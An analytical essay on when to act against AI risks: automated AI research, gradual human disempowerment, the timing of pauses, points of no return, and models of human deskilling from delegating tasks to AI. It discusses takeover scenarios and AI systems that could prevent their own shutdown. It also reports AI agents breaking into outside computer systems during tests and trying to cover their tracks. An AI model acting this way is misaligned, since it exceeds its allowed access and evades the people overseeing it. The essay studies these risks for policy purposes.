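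These figures measure activity, and a company can produce much more code or run many more agents without making better models. Anthropic's engineers, for example, ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but this doesn't mean that Claude improves eight times as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal company data to estimate how much AI's help has sped up model improvement. Its estimate, about a twofold increase, is more relevant than the increases in activity and much smaller.

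A single estimate of how fast AI is improving can't show whether AI research has passed the tipping point, after which the pace would keep rising by itself. Models could start to improve twice as fast and then stay at that pace, if each further advance takes as much extra research as better AI saves. The tipping point could also be close even if the speed-up so far is modest, because the largest acceleration would come when people's remaining share of the work became very small.

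Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, so each saw an even chance that it would arrive before his date. Those dates could easily move again, but even a much smaller chance of it arriving within a few years would justify preparing inspectors and reporting rules now. Whether that chance justifies a pause depends on how much would be lost by pausing.

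The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker than the evidence that AI is doing more of the research. Nobody has yet observed AI research accelerating by itself after people stopped contributing. People expect a sudden change mainly because of reasoning about bottlenecks. The arithmetic is sound, but it can't be used to predict how hard the remaining research will be.

### What a successful guard would leave untouched

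Guarding automated research could work perfectly and people could still lose influence elsewhere. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own best-case scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful safety work. Yet only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Strikes would therefore lose most of their force years before superintelligence arrived. The scenario also includes measures to spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible, but a ban on self-improvement would not bring those about.

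Some ways of guarding this moment could speed up the gradual loss of human influence. If companies are barred from using some of their chips for research, they can use them to run AI workers for customers instead. In an example by Larsen and Dean, shifting compute away from capability research raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, which multiplies the supply of AI labour by more than two and a half. If models can already do many people's jobs when the restriction takes effect, employers would replace those people sooner. But if most jobs need better models, slower research would protect them for longer.

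The international agreement that Burnham wants has a similar gap. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to make AI do what they want and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The compact's core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A few company heads could satisfy that principle by keeping control of their models, even if everyone else lost the power to influence those models. Burnham does also want elected governments to shape AI's future.

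Conversely, most measures against gradual dependence on AI would do little to stop AI from improving itself. Neither a tax that supports people who lose their jobs nor a rule that a human must approve every bank loan would slow down an AI laboratory. A government worried about both dangers needs both kinds of policy, and the gradual loss of human influence could eventually weaken the safeguards against self-improvement. The agreement in *Plan A* has to last until 2040, through years when companies and states would gain from breaking it and most voters could not strike to defend it because they would have no jobs.

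## The case for acting later, when more is known

Waiting lets people learn, a benefit that gets little weight in the cases for acting before people depend on AI and before research is automated. Those who start early may work on the wrong problem, safety researchers may learn more from advanced AI systems than from primitive ones, and societies may handle a technology better by responding to its actual effects than by trying to guess them in advance. Few people who make these arguments recommend doing nothing in the meantime.

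### Early effort may go to the wrong problem

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) writes that "we are nearsighted with respect to time." The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that another risk was more important, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

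The same essay gives several reasons to do other kinds of work early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. A person or organisation that improves its skills early can use them for longer. Growth compounds, so an hour spent recruiting supporters could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each depending on the one before, although Ord is least sure how much this reason matters.

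Ord therefore recommends building up general-purpose resources first, such as money, supporters and political influence, and doing most of the specific work later. These resources keep their value whatever the problem turns out to be. Workers' bargaining power and officials' ability to do a job without AI are general-purpose resources too. Applied to human influence, Ord's reasoning supports protecting them early, much as the case for acting before dependence does, and leaving the details, such as which decisions need a human, until people know more.

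The argument also relied on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert saw an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher saw the same chance by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's more recent forecasts for fully automated coding leave only a few years, so waiting for a clearer view offers less benefit. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world, and that people should spread their work across the possibilities.

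### Researchers may learn more from stronger systems

Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little is an informal version of this argument. Bostrom (2026) develops a mathematical version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

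In Bostrom's basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it might kill everyone, but safety research reduces that risk by a fixed proportion each year. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk today is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years. If research removes nine tenths a year, the best wait is less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only a hundredth a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because too many people would die of other causes before the risk fell much.

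A more detailed version lets the pace of safety research change. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study the real system instead of only its predecessors, and can use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this "safety windfall" to bring weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about another year of fast progress, then a long slowdown. In many of the scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months to a few years after building AGI and before releasing it. In some, it is also best to speed up development before AGI exists.

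He also considers what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the system is but tests can provide some evidence. The best plan is then to launch if the tests look good enough and keep working if they don't, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. People who act before such tests exist don't have that evidence.

If an early pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Bostrom lists other dangers, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends, a temporary pause that becomes permanent, and an enforcement system that makes governments more authoritarian. Most of these could also follow a late pause, so the risk of losing support for a later pause is the clearest reason to avoid pausing too soon.

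Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the model's case for speed comes from counting only people alive now, many of whom would die during a long delay, and leaving out future generations.

The model is also a poor guide to gradual disempowerment because the only catastrophe it includes is human extinction. If superintelligence left everyone healthy, long-lived and powerless, the launch would count as a success in the model.

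### Societies may adapt as AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will have time to respond because AI will take decades to transform the economy. Companies have to turn a new AI method into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently.

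Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar gap between access and use in the early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They expected adoption to be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

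If AI spreads slowly, regulators can often correct problems as they appear. For example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions based on predictions. They worry that early rules could lock in categories too soon, and that limiting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies.

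The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives two historical examples. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Meanwhile, software companies dealt with computer worms by improving their products and paying people to report flaws, without restricting access to computers.

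Resilience still requires early work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies that they think would help whatever happens with AI, including support for a free press and fair labour markets, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and early warning systems. They concede that governments have done little of this, partly because it requires many agencies and legislators to work together.

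Their own examples suggest that adaptation might work badly for a gradual loss of influence. They contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually identify the company responsible, and regulators can revoke its licence. Harm from social media is much harder to trace to a product, and regulators have been slow to act. When someone loses influence because thousands of employers and officials each delegate a little more to AI, the loss is even harder to trace to a source.

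The argument from slow adoption has also weakened since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that regulators might act too late if AI spread very quickly, but they had seen no such rapid adoption in high-stakes work. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, faster than people can guard against the risks.

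After AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release. But they also saw support for their view that problems first appear in a mild form. The public learned that agents could behave this way while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is good evidence that people can learn by waiting, with tolerable harm, at least about dangers as easy to notice as a break-in.

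More recent statements of the position leave more room for early action. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that institutions need serious reform and that slowing change can buy valuable time. They also want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give early warning of it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but people who want to guard automated research are worried about a break like recursive self-improvement.

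### Comparing an early pause with a late one

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares pauses of the same length at different dates. The model starts with the Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. A company divides its compute between serving customers, improving its AI systems and doing safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous.

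The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or rate of occurring per month, is

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of operating the current model for a month, k is the danger of each step towards a more capable model, and v is the speed at which the company takes those steps. Both h and k rise with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. A pause sets v to zero, which removes the danger from new steps. The danger from operating the current model continues, but falls as researchers learn more.

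A short pause reduces the total hazard by about mA − w for each month it lasts, where m is the knowledge researchers gain in a month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of staying at the current level for a month. At the start of Gan's scenario, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks over time because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model is more dangerous to operate. Shortly before month 16 it becomes negative, and from then on a pause at the usual level of safety research increases the total hazard.

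In this calculation, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings stay useful. Gan then relaxes both assumptions in analyzing a 12-month pause in which the compute used to improve models goes to safety research instead. Without the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent in every case.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts in month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
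|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps only if later research is more productive, or early knowledge fades, by enough to outweigh the hazard in the meantime. In this scenario, tripling the productivity of research isn't enough by itself. If half of the early knowledge fades, waiting two months lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Even when both happen, waiting nine months lowers it by just three percentage points. A larger or more sudden improvement in research, like the one Bostrom expects, could make waiting more worthwhile.

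Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous a powerful system is before its release. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so people face little harm during a pause beyond the usual deaths from other causes and a delay in the benefits. In Gan's full-speed scenario, merely operating the final model for another month would carry a risk of more than 40 percent. The break-ins during testing show that some danger comes before release, but not that it is anywhere near that large.

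Gan's early pause starts at month 0, when AI can already do all of a company's coding and many people may have come to depend on it, so it is not especially early by other standards. A pause at that point is compatible with Amodei's view of 2023, and the model supports his concern about slowing down before researchers can learn anything useful. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that cut the share of compute used to improve models from 50 to 7.7 percent would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level.

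In the model, a policy of learning first reduces the risk of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. For 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research. It then develops its AI models at the original pace, a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, it needs only an eighth of the total to do what previously took half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. But customers would receive no AI services for two and a half years.

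These percentages rest on assumed inputs. The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group also judges that strict regulation would reduce the risk to about 40 percent, and Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that figure by assuming that such regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start. The 8 percent figure applies if research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's derived value. At the full value, the risk would be 2 percent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan notes that other forecasters and surveys give much lower risks without a pause, between 5 and 25 percent. The best dates in the table would stay the same if every hazard were lower in the same proportion, so the comparison between dates is more reliable than the percentages.

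### Will people still be able to act?

Gan assumes that a regulator could order a pause in month 9 as easily as in month 0, and that the company would obey. The wider case for acting later similarly depends on people still being able to act after they have waited. People who want to act early deny that they will be. If they are right, people might lose the ability to act before they learn exactly what to do.

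If waiting would make an intervention twice as effective, but people have a 10 percent chance each year of losing the power to carry it out, waiting longer than about six and a half years does more harm than good. If waiting would make it ten times as effective, which is roughly Ord's guess for specific research, the limit is about 22 years. But if the annual chance of losing that power is 30 percent, even a tenfold improvement justifies waiting only about six and a half years.

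How long the chance to act lasts depends on who is acting and how. Bostrom points out that a company that leads its rivals by a few months can pause voluntarily only while the lead lasts. A union loses bargaining power as employers automate its members' jobs. A government's legal authority over a few AI companies could last much longer, since large data centres are hard to hide. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a government that may need to halt a training run than for workers who want a say in how their employer uses AI. But even the government's authority may be of little use to citizens if the government no longer needs them.

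People can also pay to keep their power to act while they wait. The welfare office could spend five years finding out how well AI assesses claims, provided it kept enough caseworkers assessing claims themselves to take the job back. Their salaries would buy option value, the economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open, but the office would have to pay them before it knew whether it would need the caseworkers.

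## The case that there is no single turning point

A union, a company and a government can lose the power to act at different times, and each may have several ways of acting. Some people conclude that there is no single deadline for protecting human influence, but many, which depend on who is trying to act. Much of this case comes from a debate about a short essay by Kokotajlo.

### The date when it becomes too late

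Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover*, partly with career planning in mind, that the date that matters is the point of no return, which may come years before any AI system holds political power. Someone who expects AI to take over in fifteen years and plans to study for six may therefore have fewer than nine years of useful work afterwards.

He gives three scenarios. In the first, a superhuman AI system is still contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. An AI system might need years to conquer the world, but people could no longer prevent it. In the second, no superhuman system exists. Weaker, specialised systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In the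 third, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with the best persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments won't take warnings about AI seriously, or the people giving the warnings have split up or become worse at finding the truth.

A breakthrough in safety research might rescue people in the scenario with the contained system, but it would help much less if the public had stopped listening to warnings. So even the essay that popularised the idea of a single date describes several ways of running out of time, each with a different remedy.

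### A falling ball

In the discussion of *The date of AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, a reviewer objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. Suppose somebody wants to stop a falling 1 kg ball before it hits the ground. Ignoring air resistance, the ball gains 9.8 kg m/s of momentum (mass times speed) every second. A net that can stop 49 kg m/s can stop the ball only in the first 5 seconds of its fall, and one that can stop 98 kg m/s can do so only in the first 10, so the ball's point of no return depends on which net is used.

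To decide how strong a net to buy, the buyer needs to know how fast the ball gains momentum and how long the net will take to arrive. If the net takes 7 seconds, it must be able to stop a ball with 68.6 kg m/s of momentum. The buyer can't use the date to make this decision, because the date depends on the net.

Some versions of the example are more hopeful. A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about 4.5 seconds, so even the weaker net could stop it at any point in the fall. And if a net removes 49 kg m/s of the ball's momentum before breaking, two weak nets can stop a ball that would otherwise need a strong one.

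A court order, a tax and a treaty can stop working at different times. A court can usefully order a welfare office to stop using an AI system only while the office has enough staff to manage without it. A legislature can tax AI companies as long as it can find out what they earn and they can't easily move their earnings abroad. A treaty that limits the training of advanced models works as long as inspectors can find the chips. A country could be ten years too late for the court order and still have time for the treaty. It might also use the tax to pay for caseworkers, which would make the court order practical again.

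Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping systems within acceptable limits, includes this dependence in its definitions. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a system whose rate of change depends on its current state and on an action that people choose from a permitted set. The "viability kernel" contains every starting state from which some choice of actions keeps the system within the limits forever. The "capture basin" of a target contains every state from which some choice of actions brings the system to that target. A society outside the kernel will lose too much influence at some point, whatever it does. But it can still recover if it is inside the capture basin of a state with enough influence, so its point of no return comes when it leaves that basin. Permitting more actions can enlarge the basin but never shrink it, because the old choices remain available.

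*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake and the farms around it. The lake must stay healthy and the farmers must be able to keep farming. From some states, even the most severe permitted controls can't achieve both. The remaining options include accepting looser limits, permitting more effective controls and changing how the system behaves. A government that seems to have run out of time with AI could similarly settle for less human influence, use a measure it had ruled out, or slow the spread of AI. Anyone who says it is too late should therefore say which measures they have ruled out.

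### Too late for whom?

Kokotajlo accepted the point about interventions and replied that he had always defined the date relative to a "we", meaning a group that has some influence now and could end up with much less. He thought most readers already understood this. The reviewer still objected that influence in the real world is so complicated that there is probably no usefully identifiable point of no return, and that finding one would be a surprise that needed explaining. Historians could record the day of an AI takeover but not the day of a point of no return, because that date would depend on which alternatives they considered.

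Another commenter defended the essay as a simplified model, arguing that people who assume they will keep their influence until the day of a takeover will plan badly, whatever the exact date. That defence works for career advice, since a student planning a career needs only a rough date, but it is less useful to a government that has to choose between a tax and a treaty.

Kokotajlo's later work shows how much depends on who "we" are. In 2020 he wrote about people trying to reduce AI risk, but the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, relies on the American and Chinese governments. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that a verified deal between the two governments is the least bad plan he knows of. Safety researchers can only persuade governments to make such a deal, and they might lose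 that ability long before governments lose the ability to enforce it.

Chin and colleagues give a broader reason to expect many dates. Humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control system. But the same paper attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that fail for unrelated reasons, and AI could change that. If courts, tax offices and treaty inspectors all relied on the same few AI systems, a single fault could disable all of them, and their separate deadlines would fall close together. A feedback process with a real threshold could also cause the deadlines to cluster. The reviewer's scepticism is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't rule out a single date.

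### Has most of the loss already happened?

The reviewer also argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the chance to avoid disaster is already gone. In the reviewer's account, some of it was lost when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not abandon his other work in 1960 to make AI safe, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that, if AI can't be made safe, the point of no return was 1837, because Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his ideas for a computing machine.

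These examples are partly jokes, and they count opportunities that nobody at the time could have recognised. Human influence is a practical ability, so a chance visible only in hindsight gave people little influence to lose. The examples do show how far back the date can move if we interpret what people "could" have done loosely. The commenter who defended the essay noted that, under the same loose interpretation, there may be no date at all, since somebody could always, in principle, type the code for a safe AI.

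Kokotajlo acknowledged in the essay that people might lose control gradually and might have begun to do so years ago. In the discussion, he added that he measured the loss from the influence people have now. Even if they had much more five years earlier, the date he cared about was when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". This is reasonable, because people who have already lost most of their influence still need to know when they will lose the rest.

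If influence is always measured against its current level, the date when it has "mostly dried up" never arrives. Suppose influence halves every five years and has mostly dried up once it falls to a tenth of its present level, which takes almost 17 years. Someone who asks again ten years later, when people have only a quarter of the original influence, will measure from the new level and get almost 17 years again. To get a fixed date, one has to compare influence with what a particular task requires, such as passing a law or enforcing a ban.

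How much influence people have lost is also a different question from how likely they are to lose it for good, and Sienicki and Sienicki measure the two separately. A population might have little influence today but a good chance of regaining it, or a lot of influence that it is about to lose permanently. Evidence that the decline began long ago is mainly evidence about how much influence people have already lost.

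According to an argument from August 2026, the decline began before people delegated much to AI. Kulveit and colleagues begin with institutions that serve people fairly well, and Sahoo describes human abilities weakening as a result of delegation. The newer argument is that the public's ability to reason about shared problems was already declining, which made people more willing to delegate and less able to notice the effects. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that American majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

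This evidence is only suggestive. Literacy supports public reasoning but isn't a measure of it, and both findings come from one country. Gilens and Page found that ordinary citizens had little influence over the period as a whole, which doesn't show that they once had more. Still, if the argument is right, measures that rely on public pressure have less time left than a model that assumes a healthy starting point would predict. Protecting jobs and skills from AI also wouldn't be enough, because some of the damage has other causes.

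### Soft and hard points of no return

Some people who worry about AI distinguish between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft one comes when people could still turn the systems off but won't, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on them. On this view, the soft point will probably come first and be about as difficult to reverse.

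People have already shown some reluctance to turn AI off. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, it brought the old model back for paying customers because many users missed it. But this involved one product at one company, which is far from a society that can't bring itself to turn AI off.

One objection is that political will can return, so its absence in a given year doesn't mark a point of no return. Mass unemployment might lead voters to elect opponents of AI, or frighten politicians already in office into changing their positions. A national leader might decide that the danger had become intolerable. People also disagree about whether some of these points have passed. Some think no single large country could now decide to lead a fight against advanced AI, while others can easily imagine one doing so.

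Defenders of the soft point reply that it is reached only when AI and the companies behind it have so much hold over politics that no independent will to govern remains. A passing lack of interest would not count. This definition is better, but it changes the question from what people want to whether they can still form a different view and act on it. An unpopular proposal to restrict AI could become popular within months of a disaster, but the change of opinion might achieve nothing if by then no party, official or newspaper could take up the proposal.

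The will to intervene can also return too late. If a scandal turned the welfare office's managers against their AI system after the caseworkers had left, the managers would want to intervene but lack the staff to do so. A soft point of no return can therefore do lasting damage even if it is temporary, because the means of acting may decay while nobody wants to use them.

### Estimating how fast each measure weakens

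Planners who accept these objections can still set priorities by estimating how quickly each measure is becoming less effective relative to what the situation requires, rather than by looking for a single date.

Suppose a measure has a strength of 1 when it is just enough to do its job. Its strength can fall because the measure weakens or because the problem grows, as with the falling ball. If its strength is S today and falls by a fraction d each year, the measure will stay strong enough for another ln(S)/−ln(1 − d) years. Nobody seems to have found these rates for real measures against AI, so the figures below are invented.

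| Measure | Strength today | Loss per year | Years left | Years left if strength today is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Tax | 2 | 20% | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Treaty | 1.5 | 5% | 7.9 | 21.4 |

The court order is the strongest measure today but the first to fail, and doubling its strength would gain only one more year. The treaty is the weakest and lasts longest, but how long depends heavily on the rate of loss. If that rate were 10 percent a year instead of 5, the treaty would have less than four years left. Planners would also have to subtract the time it takes to put each measure in place.

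Some of these rates can be measured. A welfare office could switch off its AI system for a week each year and count how many claims its staff handled. A tax authority could compare what AI companies pay with what it thinks they owe, and treaty inspectors could estimate what share of advanced chips they can locate.

A measure's existence on paper is a poor guide to its strength. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which institutions create formal channels for objecting to AI decisions, gain legitimacy by appearing to listen, and then delegate even more to AI. An office that counted objections might conclude that its safeguards were working well, but it would learn more by counting the objections that changed a decision.

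Some measures may become more effective over time. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay contrasted two views, that people become a little less able to steer away from catastrophe each day, and that they can do more each day because they keep learning. Both may be true, but of different measures. For example, treaty inspectors might be getting better at finding chips while the welfare office is about to lose its last experienced caseworkers. A government that could fund only one of them this year might do better to keep the caseworkers, even if it thought the treaty mattered more.

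## Does human influence have thresholds?

If human influence has a tipping point, planners who estimate how quickly a measure is weakening would be wrong to assume, as they usually do, that it will go on weakening at about the same rate. Nobody has observed such a tipping point. The evidence comes mostly from mathematical models, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

### An equation with a tipping point

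One of the simplest equations with a tipping point is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is human influence, and r is support for human participation, such as laws and jobs that give people a role. The left side is the rate at which influence changes. Influence is high near x = 1 and low near x = −1. The scale is arbitrary, so a negative x only means that influence is below the midpoint. The x on the right represents feedback, because people with influence can use it to protect what they have, while people with little tend to lose more. The −x³ term stops influence from growing or shrinking without limit.

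When support is 0, influence settles at 1 if it starts above 0 and at −1 if it starts below 0. As support falls, the high state and the dividing level move closer together.

| Support (r) | High state | Dividing level | Low state | Sudden loss that tips the high state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −1.09 | 0.67 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.11 |
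| −0.39 | none | none | −1.16 | – |

The high state disappears when r falls below −0.385, but the low state disappears only when r rises above +0.385. Because of this hysteresis, a society that has fallen into the low state needs far more support to leave it than it needed to avoid falling in.

Suppose support has dropped to −0.38 and influence is still at 0.63. Adding 0.1 of support raises influence to 0.81. If support instead drops by another 0.01 and influence slides to the low state, adding 0.1 of support raises influence only from −1.16 to −1.12, and recovery takes an increase in support of more than 0.77.

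The large push becomes necessary only after influence has fallen. If support drops to −0.39, influence takes about 23 units of time to fall from 0.63 to 0.31, and until then returning support to −0.28 would still restore it. If support drops to −0.5, the same fall takes about 2 units. Li and colleagues found this delay between a tipping point and a point of no return.

The equation has a tipping point because it includes a strong enough feedback, so it can't be evidence that human influence has one. It also describes only one kind of tipping. Hastings and colleagues note that different parts of a large system can tip at different times and trigger one another.

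### Human skill and AI capability

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) look for a threshold in people's ability to do tasks that they hand to AI. Their model tracks human capability (H) and delegation (D), the share of tasks that people hand over. Both range from 0 to 1.

dH/dt = a(H + f)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

dD/dt = cD(1 − D)(K − H) + sD(1 − D)M

The first equation is learning minus forgetting. People learn at a rate that depends on a, but only from tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing and when they are close to mastery. The small number f, which the paper sets at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. People forget at rate b, in proportion to how much they delegate.

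In the second equation, K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and c is how strongly they respond. They also copy one another. M is the average delegation in the population, and s is the strength of social pressure. Delegating reduces people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, 50 times at each level of AI capability (K). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The 6 percent increase in K from 0.85 to 0.90 cut human capability by almost three quarters. The researchers put the threshold near K = 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply.

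They also tried making people do some tasks without AI. With AI at K = 0.90, the results were:

| Tasks done without AI | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Unreliable AI had a similar effect. In a related simulation, people had a capability of 0.346 when AI failed a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

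The paper correctly describes the 20 percent rule as preserving 92 percent more capability than no rule, but people in the simulation start at about 0.8 and still lose more than 60 percent of their capability under that rule. Only the 40 percent rule keeps them above 0.5, the level the paper uses to mark resilience. If the model is right, one day a week without AI would help a profession but would not keep it competent.

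### How firm is the figure of 0.85?

In the two equations, full capability with no delegation remains a stable state until K reaches 1. The 0.85 threshold comes from the simulations, where random variation can push people into dependence at a lower K.

The threshold also seems to depend on where people start. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate 10 percent of their tasks. An AI at 0.85 is better than they are, so they have a reason to delegate more from the first step. The paper reports that when people start at 0.95 and delegate only 2 percent, their capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. A profession whose members are highly skilled when they adopt AI might therefore cope with much more capable AI than a profession of novices could. The simulations also have a setting for the range of tasks the AI can do, which appears in neither equation.

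To compare the threshold with real systems, Park and colleagues divide each AI model's scores by those of human experts on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. On this measure GPT-3.5 averages 0.57 and GPT-4 averages 0.86, so OpenAI passed the threshold when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averages 0.96. The 2023 date is uncertain because a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its average to 0.83, which is below the threshold.

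The medical score is a useful check on the model. GPT-4 matched the experts, so K = 1, and at that value the equations leave dependence as the only stable state. Taken literally, this means that doctors have been on their way to complete dependence since early 2023. The score probably overstates K, because passing an exam is a small part of a doctor's work. Park and colleagues accept that benchmarks may overstate real competence and treat their values of K as upper bounds. But AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4, so an error in the threshold's date is little reassurance about the years ahead.

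The model's fit to real data does not settle whether the threshold exists either. Park and colleagues estimate rates of forgetting from studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots, then fit the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to stand in for delegation. The fit is close and needs only three parameters. But it takes delegation from the data instead of calculating it from the second equation, so it does not test the feedback that is supposed to produce the threshold. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis".

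*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows why the omission is serious. In the paper's model, people who always delegate the same share of tasks end up at the same level of skill, whatever their initial skill. For example, if they delegate half their tasks and skill decays through disuse at twice the rate at which practice builds it, they settle at one third of full skill. Two stable states appear only when people adjust how much they delegate according to whether the AI outperforms them. Two learners who start with slightly different skill or habits can then end up far apart, one skilled and independent, the other unskilled and reliant on AI.

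In the same model, better AI leads more people to the low-skill state. It also makes the early gains in performance last longer, so people have less reason to notice what they are losing. Huang and Vishnoi found that the result still holds if people learn something from studying the AI's work, although the reliant learners then keep some skill.

Skill can also decline without a threshold. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people who get more help from AI put in less effort, and the whole long-run distribution of skill shifts down.

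### Lost skill or continued delegation?

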